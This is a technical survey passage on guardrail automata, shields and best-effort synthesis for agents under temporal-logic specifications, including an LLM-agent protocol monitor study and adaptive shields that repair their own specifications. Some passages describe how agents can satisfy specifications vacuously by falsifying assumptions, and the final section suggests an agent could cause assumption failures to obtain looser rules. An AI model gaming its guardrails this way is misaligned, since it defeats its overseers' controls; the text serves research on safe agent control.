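Let h be any finite prefix of a trace the filter allows. The filter let every move in h through, so h is consistent with some strategy σ that enforces P. If the agent followed σ from the end of h onwards, the resulting trace would begin with h and be consistent with σ, so it would belong to P. Every such h can therefore be extended into a trace in P. Because P is a safety property, any trace that violates it has a bad prefix, which cannot be extended this way, so every trace the filter allows satisfies P.

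The proof allows σ to be different for each history. The agent may switch among compliant strategies any number of times, or choose at random among the moves that pass. For safety rules, the maximally permissive shield allows the same moves.

### Why filtering does not secure liveness

Suppose an agent controls the atom p and its specification is F p. As with F up at the crossing, a breach can't be established from any finite history, so the guardrail automaton has no reachable alarm state. Aminof and colleagues give the example of an agent whose strategy is "never set p", which is not compliant. The filter allows all its moves, and the resulting trace violates F p.

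The safety proof fails here at its first step because a trace that violates F p has no bad prefix. Each prefix is consistent with some compliant strategy, but no single compliant strategy is consistent with all of them.

The filter can enforce some formulas that contain "eventually", depending on who controls which atoms. If the confirmation in G (refund → F confirmation) has to come from a bank, the rule amounts to "never refund", and the filter enforces it by blocking every refund. If the agent provides the confirmation itself, the filter must allow the refund but cannot make the agent send the confirmation.

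With a deadline, the filter can also make the agent act. If p must be true at least once in the first five rounds and the agent has not set it in the first four, the filter blocks every move in the fifth except setting p.

For agents that work in sessions, the end of the session can replace a deadline. Suppose the agent ends its session by setting an atom "over", and the designer adds the rule that "over" can become true only after a round in which p was true. The filter then blocks any earlier attempt to end the session, but the agent can still keep the session open forever without setting p. De Giacomo and colleagues remark that the multi-agent results they use exist for LTL but not yet for LTLf, its finite-trace variant. The results carry over because LTLf formulas can be translated into LTL in polynomial time, although direct constructions would probably be simpler.

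### Two edge cases

If the specification is unrealizable, no compliant strategy exists, so the automaton raises its alarm on the empty history, before anyone has moved. This happens with the rule G (up ↔ ¬train) when agent 1 moves first. Such an alarm indicates a fault in the specification and is not evidence against the agent. A filter built from this automaton would block every move, so an engineer should check whether the starting state raises the alarm before using the filter.

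The opposite case is an agent that never acts. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that every agent can choose to do nothing at any moment, and under F p the guardrail automaton never detects a violation by an agent that always does so. But it can detect one when waiting is itself a breach. If the tank is at level 1 and the agent leaves the valve closed, the level may fall to 0. No compliant strategy allows that risk, so the automaton raises the alarm in that round even if the level stays at 1.

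### What runtime enforcement can achieve

These limits fit older results from computer security. In 2000, Fred Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it before it takes a forbidden one. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. These mechanisms can always fall back on stopping the program, but an agent that stops at level 1 with the valve closed may let the tank run dry. A filter must therefore test stopping like any other move, and it needs a guarantee that some compliant move is always available, which solving the game provides.

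Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, so they can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For example, an edit automaton can hold back a refund and release it only when the program also issues the confirmation. But this works only if nothing outside the program has to react to the held action in the meantime. If the bank sends its confirmation only after it receives the refund, holding back the refund also prevents the confirmation.

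Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that it is unclear how hard it is to generate an edit automaton from a temporal-logic specification. They use an ordinary monitor and a backup controller that can keep the system safe forever if it starts in a known set of states. At each step, the main controller must submit a sequence of planned inputs. An assurance mechanism simulates the plan and checks whether it leads back to the known set without violating the specification. If it does, the mechanism applies the first input and stores the rest. If the main controller later fails to submit an acceptable plan, the mechanism uses the stored inputs to return the system to the known set, and the backup controller takes over permanently.

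This method avoids solving the game, but it can reject a safe move if the main controller has no acceptable plan to go with it. Abate and colleagues restrict the method to safety properties, arguing that ensuring liveness appears to be essentially the same problem as synthesizing a controller, which they set out to avoid. A guardrail automaton solves that problem in advance, but the restriction still applies because its filter has no move to block under F p.

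## Assumptions about other agents and guarantees for the whole system

When agent 1 at the level crossing cannot see the train, it can enforce G ¬(up ∧ train) only by keeping the barrier down forever. Drivers also need the barrier to go up at some point, so a more useful specification is

F up ∧ G ¬(up ∧ train).

If both agents move at the same time, agent 1 has no strategy that enforces this formula. Agent 2 may send the train onto the crossing in whichever round agent 1 raises the barrier, and if agent 1 never raises it, F up fails. A track sensor would not help, because agent 2 could leave the train on the crossing forever.

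Real train drivers follow a timetable, so agent 1 can rely on agent 2 to keep the train away at certain times. It is enough for agent 2 to do this in round 3, which in LTL is XXX ¬train. Agent 1 can then raise the barrier in round 3 and keep it down in all other rounds, when trains are free to pass. The much stronger assumption G ¬train would let agent 1 raise the barrier at any time, but no train could ever pass.

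### Enforcing a goal under an assumption

Aminof and colleagues define an assumption as a restriction on strategies. An assumption Θ for agent v gives a set Θ(w) of strategies for every other agent w. The set of v's compliant strategies is then

Enforceᵥ(φ, Θ) = { σ : if every other agent w uses a strategy from Θ(w), the resulting trace satisfies φ }.

If some agent uses a strategy outside its set, φ may fail, and σ still counts as compliant. Enforceᵥ(φ), with no assumption, is the set of v's strategies that enforce φ whatever the others do. The timetable at the crossing becomes

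Enforce₁(F up ∧ G ¬(up ∧ train), Enforce₂(XXX ¬train)).

The more strategies Θ allows the other agents, the fewer strategies of agent v work against all of them. If Θ(w) is empty for some other agent w, every strategy of agent v complies, whatever φ is. A designer can cause this by accident. For example, Enforce₂(G ¬up) requires agent 2 to control a barrier that only agent 1 operates. No strategy of agent 2 can do this, so Θ(2) is empty and every strategy of agent 1 complies.

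In their 2018 paper on planning, Aminof and colleagues accept a formula as an assumption only if the environment can enforce it. Fairness is one such formula. It requires that if the agent takes the same action in the same situation infinitely often, every possible outcome follows infinitely often. The environment can enforce this by cycling through the outcomes. For example, a robot delivering a parcel may sometimes fail to move from Room 1 to Room 4. Under fairness, it can still guarantee delivery, because some attempt must succeed if it keeps trying.

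### From assumptions back to traces

Ordinary synthesis has no place for a set of strategies that the others might use. Aminof and colleagues solve this with a lemma: a strategy σ enforces φ under Θ exactly when σ enforces

Cns(Θ) → φ

without any assumption. Cns(Θ) is the set of traces that the other agents could produce with strategies from Θ.

Suppose first that σ enforces the implication. If the other agents use strategies from Θ, the resulting trace belongs to Cns(Θ), so it satisfies φ. Conversely, suppose σ enforces φ under Θ, and take any trace consistent with σ. If the trace lies outside Cns(Θ), the implication holds trivially. If it lies inside, the other agents have strategies in Θ that are consistent with it. One strategy for each agent determines exactly one trace, so these strategies and σ produce this trace, which therefore satisfies φ.

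An algorithm can now build an automaton for the implication and solve the usual game on it. At the crossing, agent 2 alone controls "train", so Cns(Enforce₂(XXX ¬train)) is the set of traces with no train in round 3.

### Why a bare implication is not enough

If a designer skips Cns and asks the agent to enforce ψ → φ, where ψ describes how the other agents should behave, the agent can satisfy the implication by making ψ false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win provided that no player gets injured, and who can then keep the promise by injuring a player.

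In the formal version, the environment sends requests and the system must grant each one in the next round. The system may assume that requests keep coming forever and that the environment never repeats a request before a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies the implication from assumptions to guarantee, because after the first request the environment must either repeat it before a grant or stop sending requests, and both violate the assumptions.

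GR(1) synthesis, an efficient method for a restricted class of LTL formulas, partly prevents this. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. But if the guarantee only requires each grant to come eventually, the system can again satisfy the specification without granting anything, since it never breaks the guarantee before the assumption fails.

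The trick works only if the environment cannot enforce the assumption ψ. If the environment uses a strategy that enforces ψ, then ψ holds whatever the agent does. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) traces the use of enforceability as a test for reasonable assumptions to a 2008 paper by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann. The test is an ordinary realizability problem with the roles of agent and environment swapped.

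An agent that ends its own sessions has another way to falsify an assumption about its environment. Suppose the agent assumes that a bank will eventually confirm a payment. If LTLf semantics applied to this assumption, the agent could make it false by ending the session before the bank answered. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* prevents this by interpreting the assumption over the whole infinite trace and only the agent's goal over the finite part.

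Even when the environment can enforce ψ, the bare implication can exclude compliant strategies. Suppose the assumption is y → x, the one-round formula from the 2018 paper by Aminof and colleagues, and the agent's goal is y → ¬x. The environment can enforce the assumption only by making y false. The goal then holds whatever the agent does, so every agent strategy complies. But a strategy that makes x true when y is true violates the bare implication (y → x) → (y → ¬x).

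This difference is harmless for synthesis. Aminof and colleagues prove that if the environment can enforce the assumption, some strategy enforces the bare implication exactly when some strategy enforces the goal under the assumption. An engineer who needs only one strategy can therefore use the simpler formula. But a guardrail has to represent every compliant strategy, and one built from the bare implication would block some of them.

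### Assumptions inside assumptions

Suppose agent 2 has the goal F train ∧ G ¬(up ∧ train), which requires the train to reach the crossing at some point without ever meeting a raised barrier. Agent 2 cannot enforce this alone either, since the barrier might always be up. If agent 2 assumes ¬up, meaning that agent 1 keeps the barrier down in round 0, then the only way it can guarantee its goal is to send the train in round 0 and keep it away afterwards, because the barrier may be up in any later round.

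Agent 1 can in turn assume that agent 2 reasons in this way:

Enforce₁(F up ∧ G ¬(up ∧ train), Enforce₂(F train ∧ G ¬(up ∧ train), Enforce₁(¬up))).

Under this assumption, the train comes in round 0 and, if the barrier is down in that round, never returns. Agent 1's compliant strategies therefore keep the barrier down in round 0 and raise it later. Both agents reach their goals, although neither could do so alone.

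The algorithm works through such an expression from the inside out. At each level, it uses the lemma to turn the assumption into a set of traces, forms the implication, and computes the traces that the enforcing strategies can produce. This last computation barely changes the size of the automaton, so synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete at any depth of nesting, just like LTL synthesis without assumptions.

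These assumptions may be false. Agent 1 may assume that agent 2 enforces one formula when agent 2's specification contains another, and two agents may make contradictory assumptions about a third. Aminof and colleagues consider a manager who assigns tasks to autonomous agents and knows that each may pursue a slightly different goal or misjudge the others. The manager's specifications describe how the agents may actually behave, including the effects of their mistaken beliefs. Aminof and colleagues' 2025 version covered a single agent's point of view, with two levels of assumptions.

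### Assumptions that go round in a circle

It may seem more natural for each agent to assume that the other complies with its actual specification. With "safe" short for G ¬(up ∧ train), this gives two equations:

x₁ = Enforce₁(F up ∧ safe, x₂)
x₂ = Enforce₂(F train ∧ safe, x₁)

One could try to solve them by iteration, starting with x₁ and x₂ as the sets of all strategies. Neither agent can reach its goal against every strategy of the other, so both sets become empty. Every strategy complies when the assumptions are empty, so the next step restores the sets of all strategies, and the cycle repeats forever.

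Safety games avoid this problem because enlarging a set of positions never shrinks the set from which the agent can guarantee reaching it. Here, enlarging an assumption can shrink the set of strategies that work under it, so the process is not guaranteed to converge. Some equations of this kind have no solution.

The crossing equations have at least two solutions. In one, the train passes in round 0 and the barrier goes up later. In the other, the barrier goes up in round 0, then comes down permanently, and the train passes later. If agent 1 follows the second solution and agent 2 follows the first, they collide in round 0.

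Aminof and colleagues compare this to the problem of choosing among several Nash equilibria. If the agents can agree on a solution, they could instead agree directly on a joint plan. A solution may also include strategies that depend unnecessarily on the other agent, which is a risk for an agent that can reach its goal alone. For these reasons, the specification language does not allow an expression to appear inside its own assumption.

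### Checking the whole system

The manager also needs to know whether the agents are safe together. Let α₁, …, αₙ be the agents' sets of compliant strategies and φ a property of the whole system. Aminof and colleagues use "the model-checking problem" to mean deciding whether every combination of strategies, one from each set, produces a trace that satisfies φ. This extends ordinary model checking from one given design to every design that the specifications allow.

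The check has four steps:

1. Build an automaton for each Cns(αᵥ), the traces that agent v could produce with some compliant strategy.
2. Combine these automata into one that accepts the traces they all accept.
3. Combine the result with an automaton for ¬φ.
4. Test whether the final automaton accepts any trace.

If the automaton accepts no trace, φ holds for every combination of compliant strategies. Any trace it does accept is a real counterexample, because the trace belongs to every Cns(αᵥ). Each agent therefore has a compliant strategy consistent with the trace, and together those strategies produce it.

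This problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete. The hardness proof uses the global property "false", which no trace satisfies, so the check can succeed only if there are no traces to examine. This happens exactly when some agent has no compliant strategy. A manager should therefore test each specification for realizability first, because an unrealizable one would make every global property appear to hold.

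In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo and colleagues attribute the doubly exponential part of the complexity to the agents' specifications. The global property φ adds only a memory requirement polynomial in its length. In the worst case, adding detail to φ therefore increases the complexity less than adding it to the agents' goals or assumptions.

### A collision without a violation

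Suppose the manager lets agent 1 assume that no train will ever come, but forgets to give agent 2 any such duty:

α₁ = Enforce₁(F up ∧ G ¬(up ∧ train), Enforce₂(G ¬train))
α₂ = Enforce₂(true)

Agent 1 raises the barrier in round 0, and agent 2 sends the train in the same round, causing a collision. Agent 1's strategy still complies because it would have reached its goal against any agent 2 that enforces G ¬train, and agent 2 had no duty that it could break. A guardrail automaton for either agent would never raise an alarm, because each history remains consistent with that agent's specification.

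The system-level check finds this before either agent moves. By the lemma, α₁ contains the strategies that enforce G ¬train → (F up ∧ G ¬(up ∧ train)). If no train ever comes, there can be no collision, so the formula simplifies to F train ∨ F up. Agent 1 can always satisfy it by raising the barrier later, so Cns(α₁) contains every trace in which the train comes or the barrier goes up at some point. Cns(α₂) contains all traces. A trace with a collision in round 0 is in both sets and satisfies the negated global property, F (up ∧ train), and the check returns it as a counterexample.

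The table shows how the result for G ¬(up ∧ train) depends on whether the assumption matches the duty. Agent 1's goal is the same in each row.

| Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 enforces | Agent 2 must enforce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No train ever | Nothing | A collision is possible in any round. |
| No train ever | No train in round 3 | A collision is possible in any round except round 3. |
| No train in round 3 | No train in round 3 | No collision is possible. |
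| No train ever | No train ever | No collision is possible, but trains can never pass. |

In the second row, agent 2 does have a duty, but it is weaker than what agent 1 relies on. A manager who checked only that every agent had a realizable specification would miss the problem.

### Distributed synthesis and contracts

A single designer could also construct all the agents' strategies together, so that the agents reach a shared goal against a hostile environment even though each sees only part of what happens. This problem is called distributed synthesis, and Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1990 that no algorithm can solve it in general. An algorithm exists if the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time. Aminof and colleagues avoid this difficulty because all their agents see every completed round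 and the algorithm handles one agent's strategies at a time.

Engineers have long used another method, assume-guarantee reasoning, to divide a proof among components. Under a contract, a component guarantees some property if its surroundings satisfy an assumption. In the standard rule, the first component in a chain guarantees its property unconditionally, and each later one may rely only on the guarantees before it, so no guarantee depends on itself, even indirectly. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) builds shields for several learning agents in this way. The agents don't need to communicate while they run, and the guarantee is absolute.

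*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows why such contracts are needed with a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, just as only a raised barrier together with a train is unsafe at the crossing. A central shield that controls both agents can allow the other three pairs. Separate shields must each guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, so they allow both agents only 0. If the best reward comes from (1, 0), the agents cannot earn it. If agent 2 is obliged always to choose 0, agent 1 can be allowed to choose 1 again.

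An earlier method by Melcer and colleagues starts from one safe combination of actions and adds actions for each agent as long as every resulting combination stays safe. In the example, this could produce separate shields that allow (1, 0). But separate shields can never allow exactly the three safe pairs, because letting each agent choose either number would also allow (1, 1).

Adalat and colleagues let agents rely on one another circularly. Their contract gives every agent an obligation, written as a safety formula, and the obligations together must imply the global rule. An algorithm then looks for a region of the game in which each agent has a list of allowed actions and every combination of actions from the lists keeps the play in the region. Unlike the iteration at the crossing, this search always converges, because it operates on positions and a larger region can only make more lists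 acceptable. It also checks all the obligations together, so no agent relies on an obligation that hasn't been verified.

The experiments used six simulated environments and 15 variants of learning algorithms. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. Without contracts, the runner's shield has to allow for a holder walking away, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If contracts oblige both holders to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner pass. For three of the six environments, including this one, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen global rule. Where such shields existed, contracts improved the reward and brought it close to that of a centrally controlled team. The agents can reach the best safe reward only if the list of contracts prepared in advance includes a suitable one, and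 the search for contracts considered only very short formulas.

### An experiment with several language models

Teams of LLM agents have similar coordination problems. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that exchange messages and share resources protected by locks. An LLM wrote a protocol for each task, with one set of steps per agent. TLC, a model checker for concurrent systems, then explored every order in which the agents could act, within limits on the number of waiting messages. If TLC found a fault, such as a deadlock in which agents wait for each other forever, the LLM used the failing run to repair the protocol.

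The benchmark contained 48 tasks with three to seven agents, in settings such as software development and drug discovery. TLC accepted 62.5% of the protocols at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs. Each agent then received its part of the protocol in its prompt, and a monitor rejected any message or lock request that the protocol's list of channels and resources did not permit.

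Xia and colleagues compared four agent setups over 3,456 runs. The setup with the monitor completed the most work, 89.4% on average, and finished the task in 81.5% of runs. In a separate comparison, they kept the monitor and varied only the protocol. Agents deadlocked or kept acting endlessly without making progress in 31.1% of runs with unverified protocols and 14.1% of runs with verified ones.

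TLC had proved, within its limits, that the verified protocols were free of deadlock, but the proof applies only to agents that follow the protocol. The monitor did not check the order of agents' steps, and Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remained in the main comparison, 8.8% of runs with the monitor, to agents that took steps out of order. They suggest tracking each agent's position in its part of the protocol, which would bring the monitor closer to a guardrail automaton. TLC also did not test for livelock, so even agents that followed the protocol could have kept acting forever without making progress.

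### Business processes run by agents

De Giacomo and colleagues apply the theory of strategy sets to companies that hand parts of their processes to autonomous agents. In the full version of their expense process, the handler can approve, reject or return claims that the traveller marks as customer-facing, and the manager decides on internal ones. The environment determines whether the paperwork is good. The traveller wants approval, the handler wants good paperwork approved and bad paperwork rejected or returned, and the manager only has to reach a decision. Eighteen LTL formulas describe the process itself.

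If a central controller chooses all three strategies, it can satisfy everyone. For example, the traveller marks claims with good paperwork as customer-facing and all others as internal, the handler approves the customer-facing claims, and the manager approves the internal ones.

If the agents decide for themselves, the company can state what each may assume. Suppose the traveller assumes that the handler approves good paperwork and returns bad paperwork, and that the manager rejects everything. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the traveller can guarantee approval only by always marking claims as customer-facing. Strictly, the guarantee needs one more assumption, because their formulas allow the paperwork to be bad at every resubmission, so the claim could go back and forth forever. A designer could discover the missing assumption by testing the traveller's specification for realizability.

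The company can also leave the assumptions unspecified and let each agent expect the others to pursue their goals sensibly. If "sensibly" means using a strategy that guarantees the goal, the result is the same circular equations as at the crossing, which may have many solutions or none. De Giacomo and colleagues instead use best-effort strategies. A strategy is best-effort if no other does at least as well in every case and better in some. An algorithm starts with all strategies and repeatedly removes those that are not best-effort against the ones that remain. It never puts a strategy back, so it cannot oscillate, and it ends with a single largest solution.

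Under this solution, the traveller in the expense example marks claims with bad paperwork as internal. The handler can satisfy its own goal by rejecting such claims and has no reason to return them, but the manager might still approve them.

In all three settings, the same system-level check can test, for example, whether every claim eventually gets approval. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that all these problems can be solved in doubly exponential time, but they do not report an implementation or test the method on a real company's processes.

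### After an assumption breaks

Critics of this approach point out that a broken assumption frees the agent from all its duties. By the lemma, agent 1 only has to enforce Cns(Θ) → φ. Once the other agents have done something that no strategy in Θ allows, this implication is true whatever happens next, so every further move complies. If agent 1 assumes that no train will come in round 3 and one comes, agent 1 is then allowed to raise the barrier in front of every later train.

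Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification. A synthesis tool that minimizes circuit size, for example, may produce such behaviour because a circuit that ignores every request after a broken assumption can need fewer components.

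No method can preserve every duty in every case, because an assumption that made no difference to what the agent can guarantee would be superfluous. But a designer can limit what is lost by attaching the assumption only to the goals that need it. If a sensor shows agent 1 the train before it sets the barrier, the specification can be

G ¬(up ∧ train) ∧ (XXX ¬train → F up).

A train in round 3 then releases agent 1 only from the duty to open the road. The agent must still keep the barrier down whenever a train is present. This solution doesn't help without the sensor, because the unconditional safety rule would again force the agent to keep the barrier down forever.

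Other approaches change the goal of synthesis. Ehlers and Topcu construct k-resilient systems, which keep all their guarantees through up to k violations of the safety assumptions, if the environment then satisfies the assumptions long enough for the system to recover. Robust synthesis allows the guarantees to fail too, but tries to keep the system's violations in proportion to the environment's, for example by counting the rounds in which each occurs. If two requests arrive together and the system can grant only one, it should drop the other and then continue as normal. Counting does not work for liveness assumptions, because they do not fail in any particular round.

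Bloem and colleagues object that these methods still plan for the worst case. An environment that breaks one assumption may otherwise be harmless, and a system that cannot guarantee its goal should still try to reach it. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) therefore ranks outcomes in levels. The system enforces its guarantees if it can, even after an assumption has failed. If it cannot, it acts so that the guarantees can still hold under at least some behaviour of the environment.

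## When no strategy can guarantee the specification

If a specification is unrealizable, a synthesis tool can return a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to make every agent strategy violate the specification. The designer can use it to diagnose the problem. For the goal F up ∧ G ¬(up ∧ train) at the level crossing, one counter-strategy leaves the train on the crossing forever, so the designer can add a timetable to the assumptions or weaken the goal.

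When a specification is unrealizable, ordinary synthesis gives an agent that is already running no strategy, and a guardrail built from the formula blocks every move. But the real environment may never follow the counter-strategy. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) point out in *Best-Effort Synthesis* that the assumptions may allow behaviour that is impossible in reality, or the environment may be indifferent to the agent. The agent may therefore still succeed if it avoids moves that needlessly rule out success.

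### Comparing strategies that can fail

Strategy σ₁ dominates σ₂ for a goal if σ₁ achieves the goal against every environment strategy where σ₂ does. It strictly dominates σ₂ if it also succeeds against at least one environment strategy where σ₂ fails. Under an assumption, the comparison covers only environment strategies that enforce it.

- A strategy is dominant if it dominates every other strategy.
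- A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

Suppose the crossing operates for only two rounds. The barrier must go up at least once, but never while the train is on the crossing. In each round, agent 1 sets the barrier, then agent 2 decides whether the train comes.

| Agent 1's plan | Succeeds if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then down | The track is clear in round 0 | Best-effort |
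| Down, then up | The track is clear in round 1 | Best-effort |
| Up in both rounds | The track is clear in both | "Up, then down" strictly dominates it |
| Down in both rounds | Never | Both best-effort plans strictly dominate it |

No strategy is dominant here, because the train may come in round 0 only or in round 1 only. In *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2023) call the choice between such best-effort strategies "a gamble".

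If a sensor lets agent 1 see whether the train is there before acting, agent 1 can raise the barrier exactly when the track is clear. This strategy is dominant because it fails only if the train is there in both rounds, when every other strategy fails too. In general, a dominant strategy achieves the goal against an environment strategy whenever any strategy could. Dominance is less useful for teams because, as Finkbeiner and Passing (2022) note, a combination of dominant strategies is guaranteed to be dominant only for safety properties.

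A winning strategy is one that enforces the goal. Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. If a winning strategy exists, all best-effort strategies are winning, and if a dominant one exists, all best-effort strategies are dominant. A designer can therefore always ask for a best-effort strategy and will get a winning one whenever the goal is realizable.

### The value of a history

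A local test identifies best-effort strategies without comparing them in pairs. It gives each history one of three values:

- Winning: the agent can enforce the goal from here.
- Losing: no continuation that fits the assumption achieves the goal.
- Pending: neither of these is true.

A strategy also has a value at each history it can produce. The value is winning if the strategy succeeds against every environment strategy that fits the history and the assumption, losing if the strategy fails against all of them, and pending otherwise. A strategy is best-effort exactly when its value equals the history's value at every history it can produce.

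The table applies the test to the two-round crossing without a sensor.

| History so far | Value | Best-effort move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Pending | Up or down |
| Barrier up, no train | Winning | Down |
| Barrier up, train | Losing | Up or down |
| Barrier down, train or no train | Pending | Up |

Agent 1 has one decision in round 0 and two situations to plan for in round 1, so it has eight strategies. Three of them pass the test, and two of those differ only in what Agent 1 does after a collision.

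Dominance has a similar test, which *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) states for agents that move first. At every pending history, every move except the strategy's own must lead to a losing history. The crossing fails this test at the start, where both moves keep the goal possible. The paper also uses best-effort strategies to decide whether an agent has an excuse for a bad outcome.

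The starting value gives the designer more information than the verdict "unrealizable" does. If that value is pending, a better sensor or a stronger assumption may help. If it is losing and there is no assumption, no trace satisfies the formula, so the formula contradicts itself.

*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) uses these values to prove that a best-effort strategy always exists. The proof starts with any strategy and searches for a history where the strategy's value is too low. It replaces the strategy from that history on with one that has the highest possible value, then repeats the search. The limit of this process is a strategy that passes the test at every history.

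For a safety rule, a filter can apply the test one move at a time by blocking any move that lowers the history's value. As long as the agent never makes the history losing, the environment always has a response that does not break the rule, so the filter allows exactly the best-effort strategies.

At the crossing, however, this filter would be dangerous. If agent 1 kept the barrier down in round 0, the filter would block "down" in round 1 and force the agent to raise the barrier without knowing whether it is safe. A closed road and a collision violate the same formula, so best-effort synthesis does not rank the closed road above a collision. After a collision, the filter would no longer restrict the agent. The designer therefore has to separate the safety rule from the goal of opening the road before applying best-effort synthesis.

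### What best effort costs to compute

Best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. A direct encoding in Strategy Logic would have given an upper bound of four stacked exponentials. Aminof and colleagues (2021) avoid this by solving three games on the same board:

1. An ordinary game finds the positions from which the agent can enforce the goal under the assumption.
2. Another game finds the positions from which the environment can still keep to the assumption.
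3. A cooperative game, restricted to those positions, finds moves that achieve the goal if the environment helps.

The agent follows a winning strategy for the ordinary game wherever one exists and the cooperative strategy elsewhere. If the environment cooperates and the play reaches the winning region, the agent switches to the winning strategy and enforces the goal from then on. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes this adaptive behaviour and reports that the problem is only singly exponential in the size of the planning domain.

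*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compares three implementations that represent the games with Boolean formulas. The fastest translated the assumption and the goal separately and used one shared board for all three games, although separate boards could have been smaller. It also outperformed leading tools that compute only winning strategies. That result reflects good engineering, because finding a best-effort strategy also determines whether a winning strategy exists, so it cannot be fundamentally easier than finding a winning one.

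### Securing as many objectives as possible

Best effort applies to a single goal that the agent either achieves or misses. Many specifications are lists of goals, and an agent that cannot guarantee all of them may still be able to guarantee many. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* defines what guaranteeing as much as possible could mean, using the example of a robot that should visit five rooms.

The robot must first choose between two paths. One always leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment operates a switch that sends the robot either to Rooms 2 and 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5. Max-guarantee synthesis maximizes the set of objectives, fixed in advance, that the robot is sure to achieve, so the robot takes the path to Room 1. Max-observation synthesis maximizes the number of objectives that the robot is sure to achieve in every run, even if they differ between runs, so the robot takes the path with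 the switch.

An incremental version of max-observation also strengthens the guarantee during the run. If the robot reaches Room 2 and finds a route from there to both Rooms 4 and 5, it takes that route and visits three rooms instead of two. All the versions let users give more weight to more important objectives.

On 1,145 unrealizable benchmarks, max-guarantee solved over 50 more than any max-observation variant. Max-observation has to solve its game on the full game arena, and its targets can be complicated. For example, there are 4,845 ways to achieve 16 of 20 objectives. Max-observation secured a strictly higher value than max-guarantee on only 16 instances. The incremental version added little running time, so there is little reason to use the basic one.

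A max-observation strategy might reach its target number of objectives by giving up the most important one. The method therefore also lets a designer name objectives that the strategy must guarantee, then maximizes over the rest.

### Repairing a specification during a run

A realizable specification can also lose its guarantee while the agent is running, if an assumption turns out to be false. If the designer foresees this, a single strategy may cover several cases. Aminof and colleagues report that for any chain of assumptions from strict to loose, some strategy is best-effort under all of them. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) also deals with assumptions that contradict each other.

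In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a shield that changes its own specification to handle failures that nobody foresaw. In one case study, a mine pump must run after the water gets high, but it must be off after a sensor detects methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and if they do, no move obeys both rules.

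A checker compares each step with the assumptions. When one fails, the system pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. It uses inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the agent can still meet all the original guarantees. If so, they stay as they are.
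3. If not, the tool produces a counter-strategy, and the learning program weakens the guarantees until the specification is realizable.
4. The tool computes a new shield.

For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulation where the original assumption held and then tested them in one where it could fail. Rewards were negative because they consisted of penalties for energy use, switching and high water.

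| Controller | Success in the test | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield that steps aside when the rules conflict | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The adaptive shield obeyed the repaired rules at a much lower cost than the fixed controller, which had those rules from the start. Two algorithms that learn safety from penalties obeyed the rules throughout training but in only 1% of the tests.

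The other case study was *Seaquest*, the submarine game. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two once it had dropped to 48. The repaired specification still required that oxygen never run out, but it no longer required agents to reach divers at some depths. Agents with the original shield ran out of oxygen and scored 0 on average. Agents with the adaptive shield never ran out and averaged 59, compared with 76 for agents that had the repaired shield from the beginning. Each method had only five training runs and the scores varied widely, so the difference between 59 and 76 may be due to chance. The success measure covered only oxygen, so it does not show how many divers the agents rescued.

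The shield keeps liveness goals achievable but does not make the agent pursue them. It also cannot detect that a liveness assumption has failed. To guarantee that high water eventually clears, the mine's specification has to assume that methane repeatedly disappears for two steps in a row. The checker can only warn that this has not happened for a long time.

### Can a guardrail weaken itself?

One objection to repairing a specification is that a rule that can be weakened offers no protection. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stronger than before, but their theorem does not limit how much weaker they may become. The search tries smaller changes first, but as a last resort it can use a guarantee that is always true, which rules out no behavior.

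The theorem also does not determine which rule to relax. In the mine, the repair could have kept the duty to pump and relaxed the ban on pumping near methane. Georgescu and colleagues relaxed the duty to pump because they judged an explosion to be worse. A repair program without that judgement might have chosen differently. An agent that can cause an assumption to fail could also learn to do so to get looser rules, although in these two tests the changes came from the environment.

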